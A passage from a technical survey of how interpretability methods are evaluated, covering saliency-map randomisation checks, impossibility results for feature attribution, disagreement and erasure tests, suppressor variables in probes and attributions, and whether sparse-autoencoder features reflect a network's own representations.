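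"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" randomised the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps from the output back to the input, and compared the attribution map at each step with the original. It also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. It measured the similarity between two maps by the rank correlation of their pixel scores, with and without the signs, and by two visual measures, SSIM, which compares the structure of the images, and HOG, which compares the directions of their edges.

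Gradient maps changed, and so did maps from GradCAM, which scores regions of an image using gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change, however much of the network was random. This method computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through each ReLU. Maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together, did not change either.

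For integrated gradients, and for the simpler method of multiplying each input by its gradient, the result depended on the measure. The rank correlation with signs fell to zero almost as soon as randomisation began. Without signs it stayed high, as did the measures of visual similarity, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several steps. Adebayo and colleagues explain this by the multiplication. Suppose three pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0.9 and 0.1:

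| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Learned gradient | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Input × learned gradient | 0 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Random gradient | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Input × random gradient | 0 | 2.7 | −0.2 |

Both maps rank pixel 2 highest and pixel 1 lowest if the signs of the scores are ignored, which gives a rank correlation of 1, but including the signs reverses the order of one map relative to the other and gives −1. The size of each score comes mostly from the picture, so someone who looks only at the bright areas of such a map mostly sees the original picture.

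In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what a zero looks like, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that these results depend on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, and the pictures used to train Inception usually show one centred object. A trained network should rely on that object, and a random network may respond to it as well. The two networks' maps could therefore be similar and both correct, so their similarity would not show a fault in the method.

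One study tested attribution maps on tasks in which the correct maps for two networks should differ. In the first task, each image combined a picture from one group of categories, such as espresso, with a picture from another group, such as baboons, and the network had to name the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso on the trained network, but highlighted both pictures on a random network. The second task added shapes to handwritten digits, with one network trained to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. For the same image, each network's map highlighted the object that network was trained to identify.

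An edge detector could not have done that, so Guided Backpropagation depends on the network in at least some cases. Yona and Greenfeld compared example maps by eye, so their evidence doesn't show how often this happens. They also don't recommend the method. They conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to distinguish good methods from bad ones. A method that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass the test on every task.

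An attribution map that depends on the network's weights can still be unstable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that maps can change while the network's predictions stay the same.

### What a complete map can't show

People often use attribution scores to answer questions about small changes. An applicant may want to know whether a better credit score would help them get a loan, and a hospital may want to know whether its model is sensitive to a watermark on X-rays. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a large class of methods can be no better at answering such questions than random guessing. The class includes integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values.

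The reason is easiest to see with one feature. Completeness then forces the score to equal f(x) − f(x′), whatever the function does in between. These three functions all equal 0 at the baseline x′ = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2:

- f(x) = x/2, which is rising at 2;
- f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at 2;
- f(x) = x up to 1.5 and 3 − x after that, which is falling at 2.

Every complete method gives x a score of 1 in all three cases, so the score can't show whether increasing x would raise the output, leave it unchanged or lower it. The gradients, which are 0.5, 0 and −1, do show this.

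To extend this to many features, Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the method is also linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get by itself. They also assume that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black image normally does. Finally, they assume that the class of possible networks includes functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

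Now suppose someone uses a feature's score to decide between two ways the network might behave near the input, such as rising and falling. Under these assumptions, any rule for deciding satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule outputs "falling" for a network that is falling, and specificity is the probability that it doesn't output "falling" for one that is rising. Each is calculated for the network on which the rule does worst. No rule can beat tossing a coin, which gives 0.5 for both.

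The theorem concerns worst cases, so the scores might still be informative for the networks that real training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted how the network's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to the network's outputs near the input) did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On the image datasets, all of the methods were close to guessing.

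Despite these results, all of these methods recover how a linear network behaves, and the gradient is reliable if the change is small enough. For larger changes, people can alter the feature and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues show how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than the input. Suppose the aim is to detect whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. For one feature, their formula gives a chance of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, with five random changes. For ten features that may change together, it takes about 20,000 runs to have a chance of over 90%, so the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features.

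The theorem counts against a common use of complete maps, which is to infer from a score near zero that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers used Shapley values to draw this inference about the effect of certain eligibility criteria on the measured benefit of treatment. The inference is invalid in general, because a feature can have a score of zero and still affect the output. A complete map can still be right about the quantity it computes, as in the three examples, where the score of 1 is the correct difference from the baseline.

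### When methods disagree

Different attribution methods will probably give different answers when run on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often seen such disagreement. One had seen a case where one method showed a bankruptcy counting towards the denial of a loan and another showed it counting against denial.

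Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, the gradient, the gradient times the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They defined six measures of agreement based on the interviews. One is feature agreement, the proportion of features that two top-k lists share. Another is rank agreement, which counts only shared features that are in the same position in both lists. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the 11 highest-scoring words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On images, the rank correlation between the pixel scores of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. LIME and SHAP, which scored whole regions instead of pixels, shared 95% of their top features.

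Some of the higher figures are weak evidence that the methods agree. One dataset, used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, has only seven features, and Krishna and colleagues compared the top five. Any two lists of five out of seven share at least three features, so feature agreement on this dataset can't fall below 0.6.

Which methods disagree is more informative than how much they disagree. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with the gradient times the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as one would expect if the two pairs measure different things. For the linear function y = 2x₁ + x₂ at (1, 5), the gradient is (2, 1), while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give (2, 5). These maps rank the features in opposite orders, but both are correct. The gradient compares the effects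 of equal changes in each feature, while integrated gradients compare how much each feature's change from the baseline contributed to the output.

A change of units can also produce this kind of disagreement. If someone converts a network's temperature input from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the weights to match, the gradient becomes 1.8 times as large because a Celsius degree is a bigger step. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) lists this as a change that should not affect attributions, and integrated gradients stay the same.

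If two methods are meant to estimate the same quantity but disagree, at least one is wrong. Krishna and colleagues found that disagreement for neural networks was similar to or stronger than for simpler models, and suggest that complex models may be harder to approximate. Agreement is weak evidence of correctness, though, because methods can share a flaw. For example, integrated gradients and gradient times input both preserved the outline of a bird in the input image even when the network's weights were random.

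In a survey that showed practitioners conflicting attribution maps, 86% of responses revealed either an arbitrary rule for choosing between them, such as always trusting a favourite method, or no idea how to resolve the conflict.

### Deleting what a map highlights

In erasure tests, researchers remove the parts of the input that a map scores highest and check whether the output changes. In the image version, called pixel flipping, they randomly alter the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the network's confidence falls.

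Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out the main weakness of this test in 2017. A photograph with a few hundred scrambled pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network's confidence may fall because the image is strange, whether or not those pixels mattered. A map that scatters high scores across the picture could beat one that correctly highlights a small patch, because scattered noise disrupts the network more.

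Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tries to avoid this by retraining the network on data without the highlighted features, so the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But it then tests a different network from the one the map describes. Suppose two symptoms always occur together and the original network uses only one of them. If researchers delete that symptom and retrain, the new network can use the other and be just as accurate. The test will then count against the map even though the map was right. Krishna and colleagues add that people who need explanations often have no access to the model and so can't retrain it.

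Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much the way of removing words matters for language models. They kept the 20% of words that a map scored highest, removed the rest, and calculated how much of the original prediction survived:

retention = (score with kept words − score with no words) / (original score − score with no words).

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for being positive and gives an empty text 0.50. The map highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the score to 0.72, which keeps 0.22 of the original 0.28 lead over the empty text, so retention is 0.79. Replacing them instead with words from unrelated reviews, which keeps the text the same length, lowers the score to 0.61 and retention to 0.39.

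Basu and Chakraborty also compared each map's top-scoring words with 50 random selections of the same number of words, and recorded how often the map's words did better. They tested seven language models on four tasks, with one map based on gradients and another based on attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between words. In 18 of 56 cases with deletion, the map's words did better less than half the time, which made them worse than random ones. Most of these were gradient maps that gave the highest scores to words like "a" at the start of a sentence.

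On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the attention map for one Llama model beat random words 86.4% of the time when words were deleted, but only 42.6% when they were replaced. Deletion didn't always give the higher figure. On long film reviews, the same model's map scored 71.3% with deletion and 91.8% with replacement. Switching the method of removal moved 5 of the 28 attention-map comparisons across Basu and Chakraborty's threshold for positive evidence. Replacement has its own problem, because the new words may still contain hints about the right answer.

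Their comparison with random words also shows a weakness in older tests. Removing words almost always makes a prediction worse, so a large drop after removing the words a map marks as important supports the map only if removing random words causes a smaller drop.

A deletion test can also be circular. Value zeroing is an attribution method that scores a word by zeroing it and recording the effect on the prediction. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) observes that this method should in theory rank first if the test measures the same change in probability. That is the right result for someone who wants to know the effect of deleting a word, but it doesn't show that value zeroing is also best at measuring how the model uses the word in ordinary text.

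### Tests with known answers

The alternative is to test attribution methods on networks whose workings are already known. XAI-Units does this with networks that Lee and colleagues mostly built by hand instead of training. A researcher knows which features a hand-built network uses, but can't be sure of this for a network trained on synthetic data. Even if only three features matter in the data, the trained network may be imperfect or rely on something else, so a map could be right about the network and still differ from the expected answer.

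Each network isolates one kind of behaviour. In one, a feature cancels the effect of another. In another, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. If the scores of two classes are x₁ + c and −x₁ + c, the probability of the first class is σ(2x₁), which does not depend on c. The correct attribution to c is therefore zero for the probability, but not for the first class's raw score. The collection also includes a test for language models, in which the correct answer is a trigger inserted into the text. Lee and colleagues used the tests to find a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements an attribution method, an error that might otherwise have been mistaken for a disagreement between methods.

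Hand-built networks are much simpler than language models, so a method that passes these tests may still fail on a language model. In a large model, researchers can control what the model learns instead of how it works. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) does this for the related task of tracing a model's answer to the training documents responsible for it. Its benchmark trains language models on fictitious facts, so researchers know which documents taught each fact. Standard methods average their scores over a whole document, but the evidence was concentrated in a few tokens. Counting only the highest-scoring tokens raised the proportion of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

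Another option is to change a text in a known way and check whether attribution recovers the change. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) did this for attributions to SAE features inside a language model, using pairs of texts that differed only in whether some sentiment words were present. Attribution recovered the difference with an AUROC of 0.792 when the words had been inserted, but only 0.520, barely better than guessing, when they had been deleted.

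Xie and Al-Moubayed also compared the attributions with the effects of ablating and steering the features. Scores calculated separately for each text were better than averaged scores at predicting whether a feature pushed the output up or down. The separate scores seemed better at ranking features by importance as well, but this advantage came from which features were active. They conclude that direction and importance need separate tests, and that agreement between attribution methods can't replace an intervention.

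The poor result for deletions may have the same cause as the score of zero for a stopped heart. An SAE feature that has become inactive has a strength of zero. If the baseline is also zero, integrated gradients always gives the feature a score of zero, even if its absence changed the output.

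## Can a readout give weight to something that carries no information?

Even the best possible predictor can give a large weight to an input that is statistically independent of what it predicts.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) gives a medical example. A model diagnoses a disease from a physiological marker and the patient's sex. The disease is equally common in men and women, so sex alone can't predict it, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. By subtracting the normal level for the patient's sex, the model diagnoses more accurately than it could from the marker alone. Statisticians call an input like sex here a suppressor variable, because it helps a predictor by cancelling noise in another input.

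### The two-variable example

Suppose a label y is equally likely to be 1 or −1, and a model has to predict it from two inputs:

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are noise, and x₂ is independent of the label. Stefan Haufe and colleagues introduced this example in a 2014 paper on brain imaging. If the two noises were identical, x₁ − x₂ would equal y exactly, so the ideal weights would be (1, −1).

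Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use noises that are similar but not identical, with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. The ratio of the optimal weights is then

w₂/w₁ = −0.8 × √0.8 / √0.5 = −1.01,

and scaling the weights to length 1 gives w = (0.70, −0.71). The input that is independent of the label has the slightly larger weight. It earns that weight, too. A model that uses only x₁ is right 87% of the time, and one that uses both inputs is right 97% of the time. A model that uses only x₂ can do no better than guess.

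One can recover the truth by multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data. The label adds 1 to the variance of x₁, making it 1.8. The variance of x₂ is 0.5, and the covariance between the inputs is 0.8 × √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.506. So the two entries are

1.8 × 0.703 − 0.506 × 0.711 = 0.91

0.506 × 0.703 − 0.5 × 0.711 = 0.

The result is proportional to (1, 0), which is the direction in which the label actually moves the inputs.

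### Filters and patterns

The 2014 paper calls the weights a filter and the result of the multiplication a pattern. Multiplying the inputs by the filter extracts a signal, and the pattern shows how that signal appears in the inputs. Each entry of the pattern is the covariance between one input and the model's output. The entry for x₂ is zero because the model has removed from its output everything that varies with x₂.

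A probe's weight vector is a filter, so someone who searches it for neurons that carry information about truth may pick out neurons that only help to cancel noise. A probe's weights and its pattern can be very different in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares them for 150 probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median similarity was 0.30 for one language model and 0.23 for the other, so the typical angle was over 70 degrees. The pattern was almost the same as the difference between the two classes' average activations (similarity 0.99). It was also more stable when the researchers trained each probe five times on different subsets of the questions. The two least similar weight vectors had a median similarity of 0.82 for one model and 0.84 for the other,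 compared with 0.99 for the patterns.

The filter is still the right choice for detecting whether a property is present, because it is built to separate the classes. A pattern is better for changing an activation the way the property would. In the two-variable example, switching the label from −1 to 1 raises x₁ by 2 and leaves x₂ alone, but adding a multiple of the filter would also lower x₂. This may partly explain why Marks and Tegmark's difference-of-averages direction changed a model's answers so much more than the direction from logistic regression.

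In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) tested both kinds of vector, patterns and filters, as concept directions in image classifiers. They inserted concepts into images so that they knew how each concept changed the activations. Patterns were closer to the true direction at every layer they tested in one network, while filters separated the images better. They also built a toy model that ignores a concept completely, so its measured sensitivity to that concept should be zero. It was always zero when they used the pattern as the concept direction. When they used the filter, the measured sensitivity depended on the direction of the noise, so the model could seem to respond to the concept it ignored.

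The choice of vector also affected attempts to repair a network. Pahde and colleagues trained classifiers on skin photographs in which some melanoma images had a timestamp, which the classifiers learned to use as a shortcut. The researchers then trained the classifiers further, penalizing sensitivity along the timestamp direction. Before this further training, a ResNet18's accuracy was 54% when every test image had a timestamp. Using the pattern as that direction raised accuracy to 73%, while using various filters gave between 54% and 60%. But the pattern also lowered accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, a larger loss than any filter caused.

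Patterns have the opposite weakness to filters, because they include everything that varies with the label, even if the model doesn't use it. If a third input were a noisy copy of the label and the model ignored it, its entry in the pattern would still be positive. Replacing a truth probe's weights with a pattern therefore doesn't help distinguish truth from popularity if the two are correlated in the data.

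### Which attribution methods credit a suppressor

In a linear model, the gradient is the weight vector, so a gradient map is a filter too. Several other methods reduce to the weights or to the weights multiplied by the inputs. This table shows some of them applied to the two-variable model at the input (1.6, 0.6), where the model's output is 0.70. The baseline for integrated gradients is (0, 0).

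| Method | Result for x₂, which is independent of the label |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.71 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.43 |
| SHAP, treating the inputs as independent | −0.43 |
| SHAP, allowing for their correlation | −0.07 |
| Setting x₂ to zero | Average squared error rises by 0.25 |
| Shuffling x₂ between examples | Average squared error rises by 0.51 |
| Smallest change that reverses the prediction | Raise x₂ by 0.50 and lower x₁ by 0.49 |
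| Pattern | 0 |

Haufe and colleagues use such cases to define a test for attribution methods. A method has the statistical association property if every feature it gives nonzero importance is statistically associated with the label. Every method in the table except the pattern lacks this property. So do LIME, layer-wise relevance propagation, its generalisation deep Taylor decomposition, and partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one input. The methods that give x₂ zero importance, such as the pattern and a version of Shapley values based on explained variance, use correlations in the data as well as the model.

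Erasure tests don't reveal the problem. Setting x₂ to zero lowers the model's accuracy from 97% to 87%, so a map that highlights x₂ would appear faithful. Looking only at the highest-scoring features doesn't help either, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative input.

Wilming, Budding and colleagues measured the effect on images of 8 by 8 pixels. The class affected patches in the upper left and lower left, and a distractor unrelated to the class affected the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets and checked how well each method separated the pixels associated with the class from the others. Even when the classifiers were almost perfect, LIME had a median AUROC of only about 0.6, while patterns came close to 1. Some methods, including layer-wise relevance propagation, gave more importance to the upper right, which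 only the distractor affected, than to the lower left, which only the class affected.

### Are the scores wrong?

One can reply that these scores correctly describe the function the model computes and are wrong only if someone reads them as describing the data. The model's output falls when x₂ rises, so a score of zero would misdescribe this function. By this argument, the benchmark on small images penalises LIME for failing to describe the data, which it was never meant to do.

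In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare the two versions of SHAP in the table and argue that the right choice depends on the application. For a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by their scores and set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used the version that treats inputs as independent, because it credits only features the model uses. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. The version that allows for correlation found more of the 40, because it also credited genes that the model had left out in favour of similar ones.

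But allowing for correlation doesn't guarantee the statistical association property. In the two-variable example, it lowers the suppressor's score, but not to zero. It can also assign importance to an input that the model doesn't contain. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict mortality without body mass index, and this version of SHAP still assigned body mass index some importance because it correlates with inputs the model does use.

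The reply works for a developer who wants to remove unused inputs, or for anyone who wants to know how the output would change. Haufe and colleagues argue that many other uses of maps need more than this. A loan applicant might follow the advice in the second-to-last row of the table by raising x₂ and lowering x₁. This would change the bank's prediction but not the applicant's ability to repay, since neither input affects the label. That may be enough for the applicant, but a doctor who chose a treatment this way could change the predicted outcome without helping the patient.

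An auditor who checks a model for discrimination can also misread an attribution map. Suppose the marker in the medical example averages 10 in healthy women and 12 in healthy men, and the disease adds 3 for both. A fair model subtracts 2 from men's readings, and the map correctly shows that sex affects its output. If the auditor concludes that the model treats being male as evidence about the disease and has sex removed as an input, healthy men will score 2 points higher than healthy women, and the model will be less fair.

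The same ambiguity affects the search for shortcuts. *Feature salience* (2026) points out that a watermark can get a high score because the model uses it to remove unwanted variation, rather than because it predicts the class. Attribution alone can't distinguish these cases. Similarly, a scientist looking for brain regions involved in a disease would get false positives from regions that only help to cancel noise.

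The reply is much weaker for probes, because a probe's weights describe a function that the researcher fitted, which is seldom of interest in itself. An attribution map describes the network that people want to understand, so an accurate map has some value.

### No information alone

The statistical association property is also limited, because it considers each input separately. In the two-variable example, x₂ carries no information about the label by itself but a lot in combination with x₁. When x₁ is 0.5, the label has a 97% probability of being 1 if x₂ is 0. If x₂ is 1, the probability falls to 3%, because noise then probably accounts for the value of x₁. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as collider bias, an association between two causes that appears once their common effect is known. Here the common effect is x₁, which both the label and the noise influence.

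If a label depends on whether two independent inputs have the same sign, neither input alone is associated with the label, but together they determine it completely. Any method that gave these inputs importance would violate the property as Haufe and colleagues define it. The property is therefore too strict for interactions like this one, although Haufe and colleagues present it as a necessary condition for the uses they discuss.

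### Attempts at repair

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, extend patterns to non-linear models with a method called PatternLocal. It first fits a linear approximation to the model around one input, as LIME does. It then takes real training examples, gives more weight to those near that input, and computes how each feature varies with the approximation's output ỹ:

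aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ỹ) / (Var(ỹ) + λ),

where λ is a constant that keeps the estimate stable.

Their toy example has two signals, s₁ and s₂, and a distractor d. The label is the sign of s₁s₂, and the inputs are x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d and x₃ = d. The best classifier uses the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). When s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and d = 0.5, the gradient of this product is (1, 2, 1), so x₃ gets the same score as x₁. But the covariance of x₃ with the linear approximation is proportional to 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, so PatternLocal gives x₃ no importance.

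This calculation uses the covariances of the whole dataset. If the method uses only examples very close to the input, those examples vary by about the same amount in every direction, and multiplying by their covariance hardly changes the weights. The neighbourhood therefore has to be wide enough to include the correlated noise but narrow enough for a linear approximation to fit.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on images of shapes in noise, where they knew which pixels mattered. It did much better than other attribution methods on the non-linear tasks. But when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was correlated, simple edge detectors did as well or better. The researchers had also tuned each method's settings against the correct maps for a separate set of images, and people explaining a real model don't have such maps. PatternLocal requires representative training data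 in which the same feature means roughly the same thing in every example. Brain scans taken from a standard angle meet this condition, but ordinary photographs often don't.

Another approach is to remove correlations between the inputs before training the model. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on the two-variable example, and only partial regression removed the suppressor's influence.

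## Are sparse-autoencoder features features of the network?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns from a large collection of a network's activations, and its training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active directions. It doesn't need labels, as a probe does, or an output to explain, as an attribution map does. The training uses no information about what the network does with its activations, so the common interpretation of these directions as the units in which the network itself represents things needs separate evidence.

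### Good reconstruction with the wrong directions

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance,

EV = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − E[h]‖²,

where E is the average over activations. It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that is no better than always guessing the average activation.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing any of the network's features. Suppose the activations lie in a plane and the dictionary has 36 directions, 10 degrees apart. Every activation is within 5 degrees of one of these directions, so using that direction alone leaves at most sin²(5°), or 0.8%, of the activation's squared length unexplained. This is true whatever the network's features are, because the directions were fixed without looking at the activations. Covering a space of 2,304 dimensions this densely would take an impossible number of directions, but combining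 a hundred or so can still reconstruct a good part of an activation.

Under some conditions, reconstruction does determine the directions. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, adapt a theorem about dictionaries in which at most k directions are active at a time. It assumes that different lists of strengths always produce different activations. There is then a set of activations for which any two such dictionaries that reconstruct it exactly must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their directions. For d directions, the set contains

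k × C(d, k)²

activations, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions out of d. With 16 directions and 3 active at a time, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800. Fewer may be enough in practice, since Song and colleagues recovered 16 known directions almost perfectly from 50,000 activations. But a real SAE has tens of thousands of directions and doesn't reconstruct activations exactly, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

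Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery on a larger synthetic problem. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with the correct dictionary size and average number of active directions. TopK keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps an average of k per activation across a batch, so some activations can use more directions than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

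When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200. A feature counted as recovered if a learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

In real networks some features are far more common than others, so Korznikov and colleagues also varied the frequencies, from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in a hundred. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little reconstruction error, so explained variance is least informative about the rarest features. Those may be the features that matter to someone looking for signs of a rare behaviour, such as deliberate deception.

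TopK's advantage also depends on choosing k well, and nobody knows the right k for a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes an experiment with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them with k = 20 but only 23.4% with k = 50.

### SAEs with frozen random parts

Real activations come with no list of true features, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether an SAE could do well on these tests if training could not change some of its main parts. They built three such baselines:

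- In the frozen decoder, the dictionary directions are random and stay fixed. Only the encoder and biases learn.
- In the frozen encoder, the weights that determine which activations each feature responds to are random and fixed. Training can still adjust the features' thresholds and their directions in the dictionary.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the dictionary directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allows a turn of about 37 degrees.

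They trained these alongside ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B. They measured explained variance, how well a language model could use a feature's description to predict which texts activate it, and how accurately the single best feature for a concept identified that concept (sparse probing). They also tested causal editing by swapping feature strengths between the names of two cities. A good edit would make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other answers about Paris, such as which language people speak there.

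On the descriptions, the best baseline scored 0.87 and the trained SAE 0.90. The other results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with about 160 active features, were:

| | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

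The baseline scores closest to the trained SAE's, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across two models, three layers and several designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

Some of the ties are also uninformative. The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly have shown a difference.

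The soft-frozen decoder is only partly random. In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction s is almost perpendicular to any particular feature f. Training can turn it into 0.8s + 0.6f, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, well short of a match but far above chance. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit, which required a similarity of at least 0.95 with the starting direction and so allowed only about 0.31 with the feature. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the performance on these two tests remained.

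These results are stronger evidence against the tests than against SAEs. An SAE with random directions can score 0.69 on sparse probing, so a trained SAE's score of 0.72 is poor evidence that it has found the network's features. Among 73,728 directions, one is likely to correlate with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation and recommend the baselines as a minimum check for new designs.

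### Features of the activations and features of the model

Even an SAE that described the activations perfectly could miss the variables the network uses. Suppose a layer represents a blue square, a red square, a blue circle and a red circle, each as the sum of a colour direction and a perpendicular shape direction, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with the four directions "blue", "red", "square" and "circle" reconstructs every activation with two active directions. A dictionary with one direction for each object also reconstructs every activation, but with only one active direction. If all directions have length 1, the strengths total 2 in the first dictionary and 1.41 in the second.

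Training for sparsity therefore favours the dictionary of whole objects. A researcher who used it would find an interpretable feature for blue squares but none for blue. Changing the penalty on active features wouldn't help, because the dictionary of whole objects would still be sparser. The evidence that colour and shape are separate variables is in the later layers, which the SAE isn't trained on.

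The activations can also contain structure that the network doesn't use. If two inputs x and y always lie on some complicated curve, the activations will trace a curve too, even in a network that treats x and y as unrelated. An SAE may use many features to represent different segments of this curve. Other structure is a by-product of computation. A layer might approximate x² by feeding x into ten ReLU neurons and taking a weighted sum of their outputs. Later layers depend on only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of outputs, and the outputs alone may not reveal which one.

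The argument doesn't establish how often SAEs go wrong in these ways, but it is a reason to give the decomposition more information about the computation, for example by training on several layers together or by decomposing the network's weights. Transcoders are one attempt at this, since they approximate how a component turns its input into its output, whereas an SAE only reconstructs activations at one place.

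Networks with random weights are an extreme test, because they have learned nothing from training but their activations still reflect the statistics of the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. They asked another language model to describe a sample of features, then tested whether the descriptions could identify the tokens on which each feature was active. In the larger models, descriptions for random networks did about as well as those for trained ones. Descriptions scored close to chance in a control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding.

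The control suggests that an SAE can correctly identify structure in the activations that comes from the text rather than the network. A random network still gives the word "the" the same embedding each time, and its layers can preserve that regularity. If an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, a sum of the same number of new directions with the same strengths.

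Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different tokens activate each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few. So SAEs on trained networks do capture something that training produced, but the usual scores don't reflect it.

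### Splitting and absorption

As dictionaries get larger, one feature often splits into several. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with separate features for words starting with a capital "L" and a small "l". This is fairly harmless, since a researcher can easily identify both features and combine them. Absorption, which the same study identified and named, is harder to notice. It occurs when a feature seems to represent a general property but doesn't activate on certain examples of it, because a more specific feature activates instead.

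The sparsity price is enough to cause this. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" as (0, 1). The word "sun" then has the activation (1, 0), and "short", which has both properties, has (1, 1). Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both words perfectly:

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
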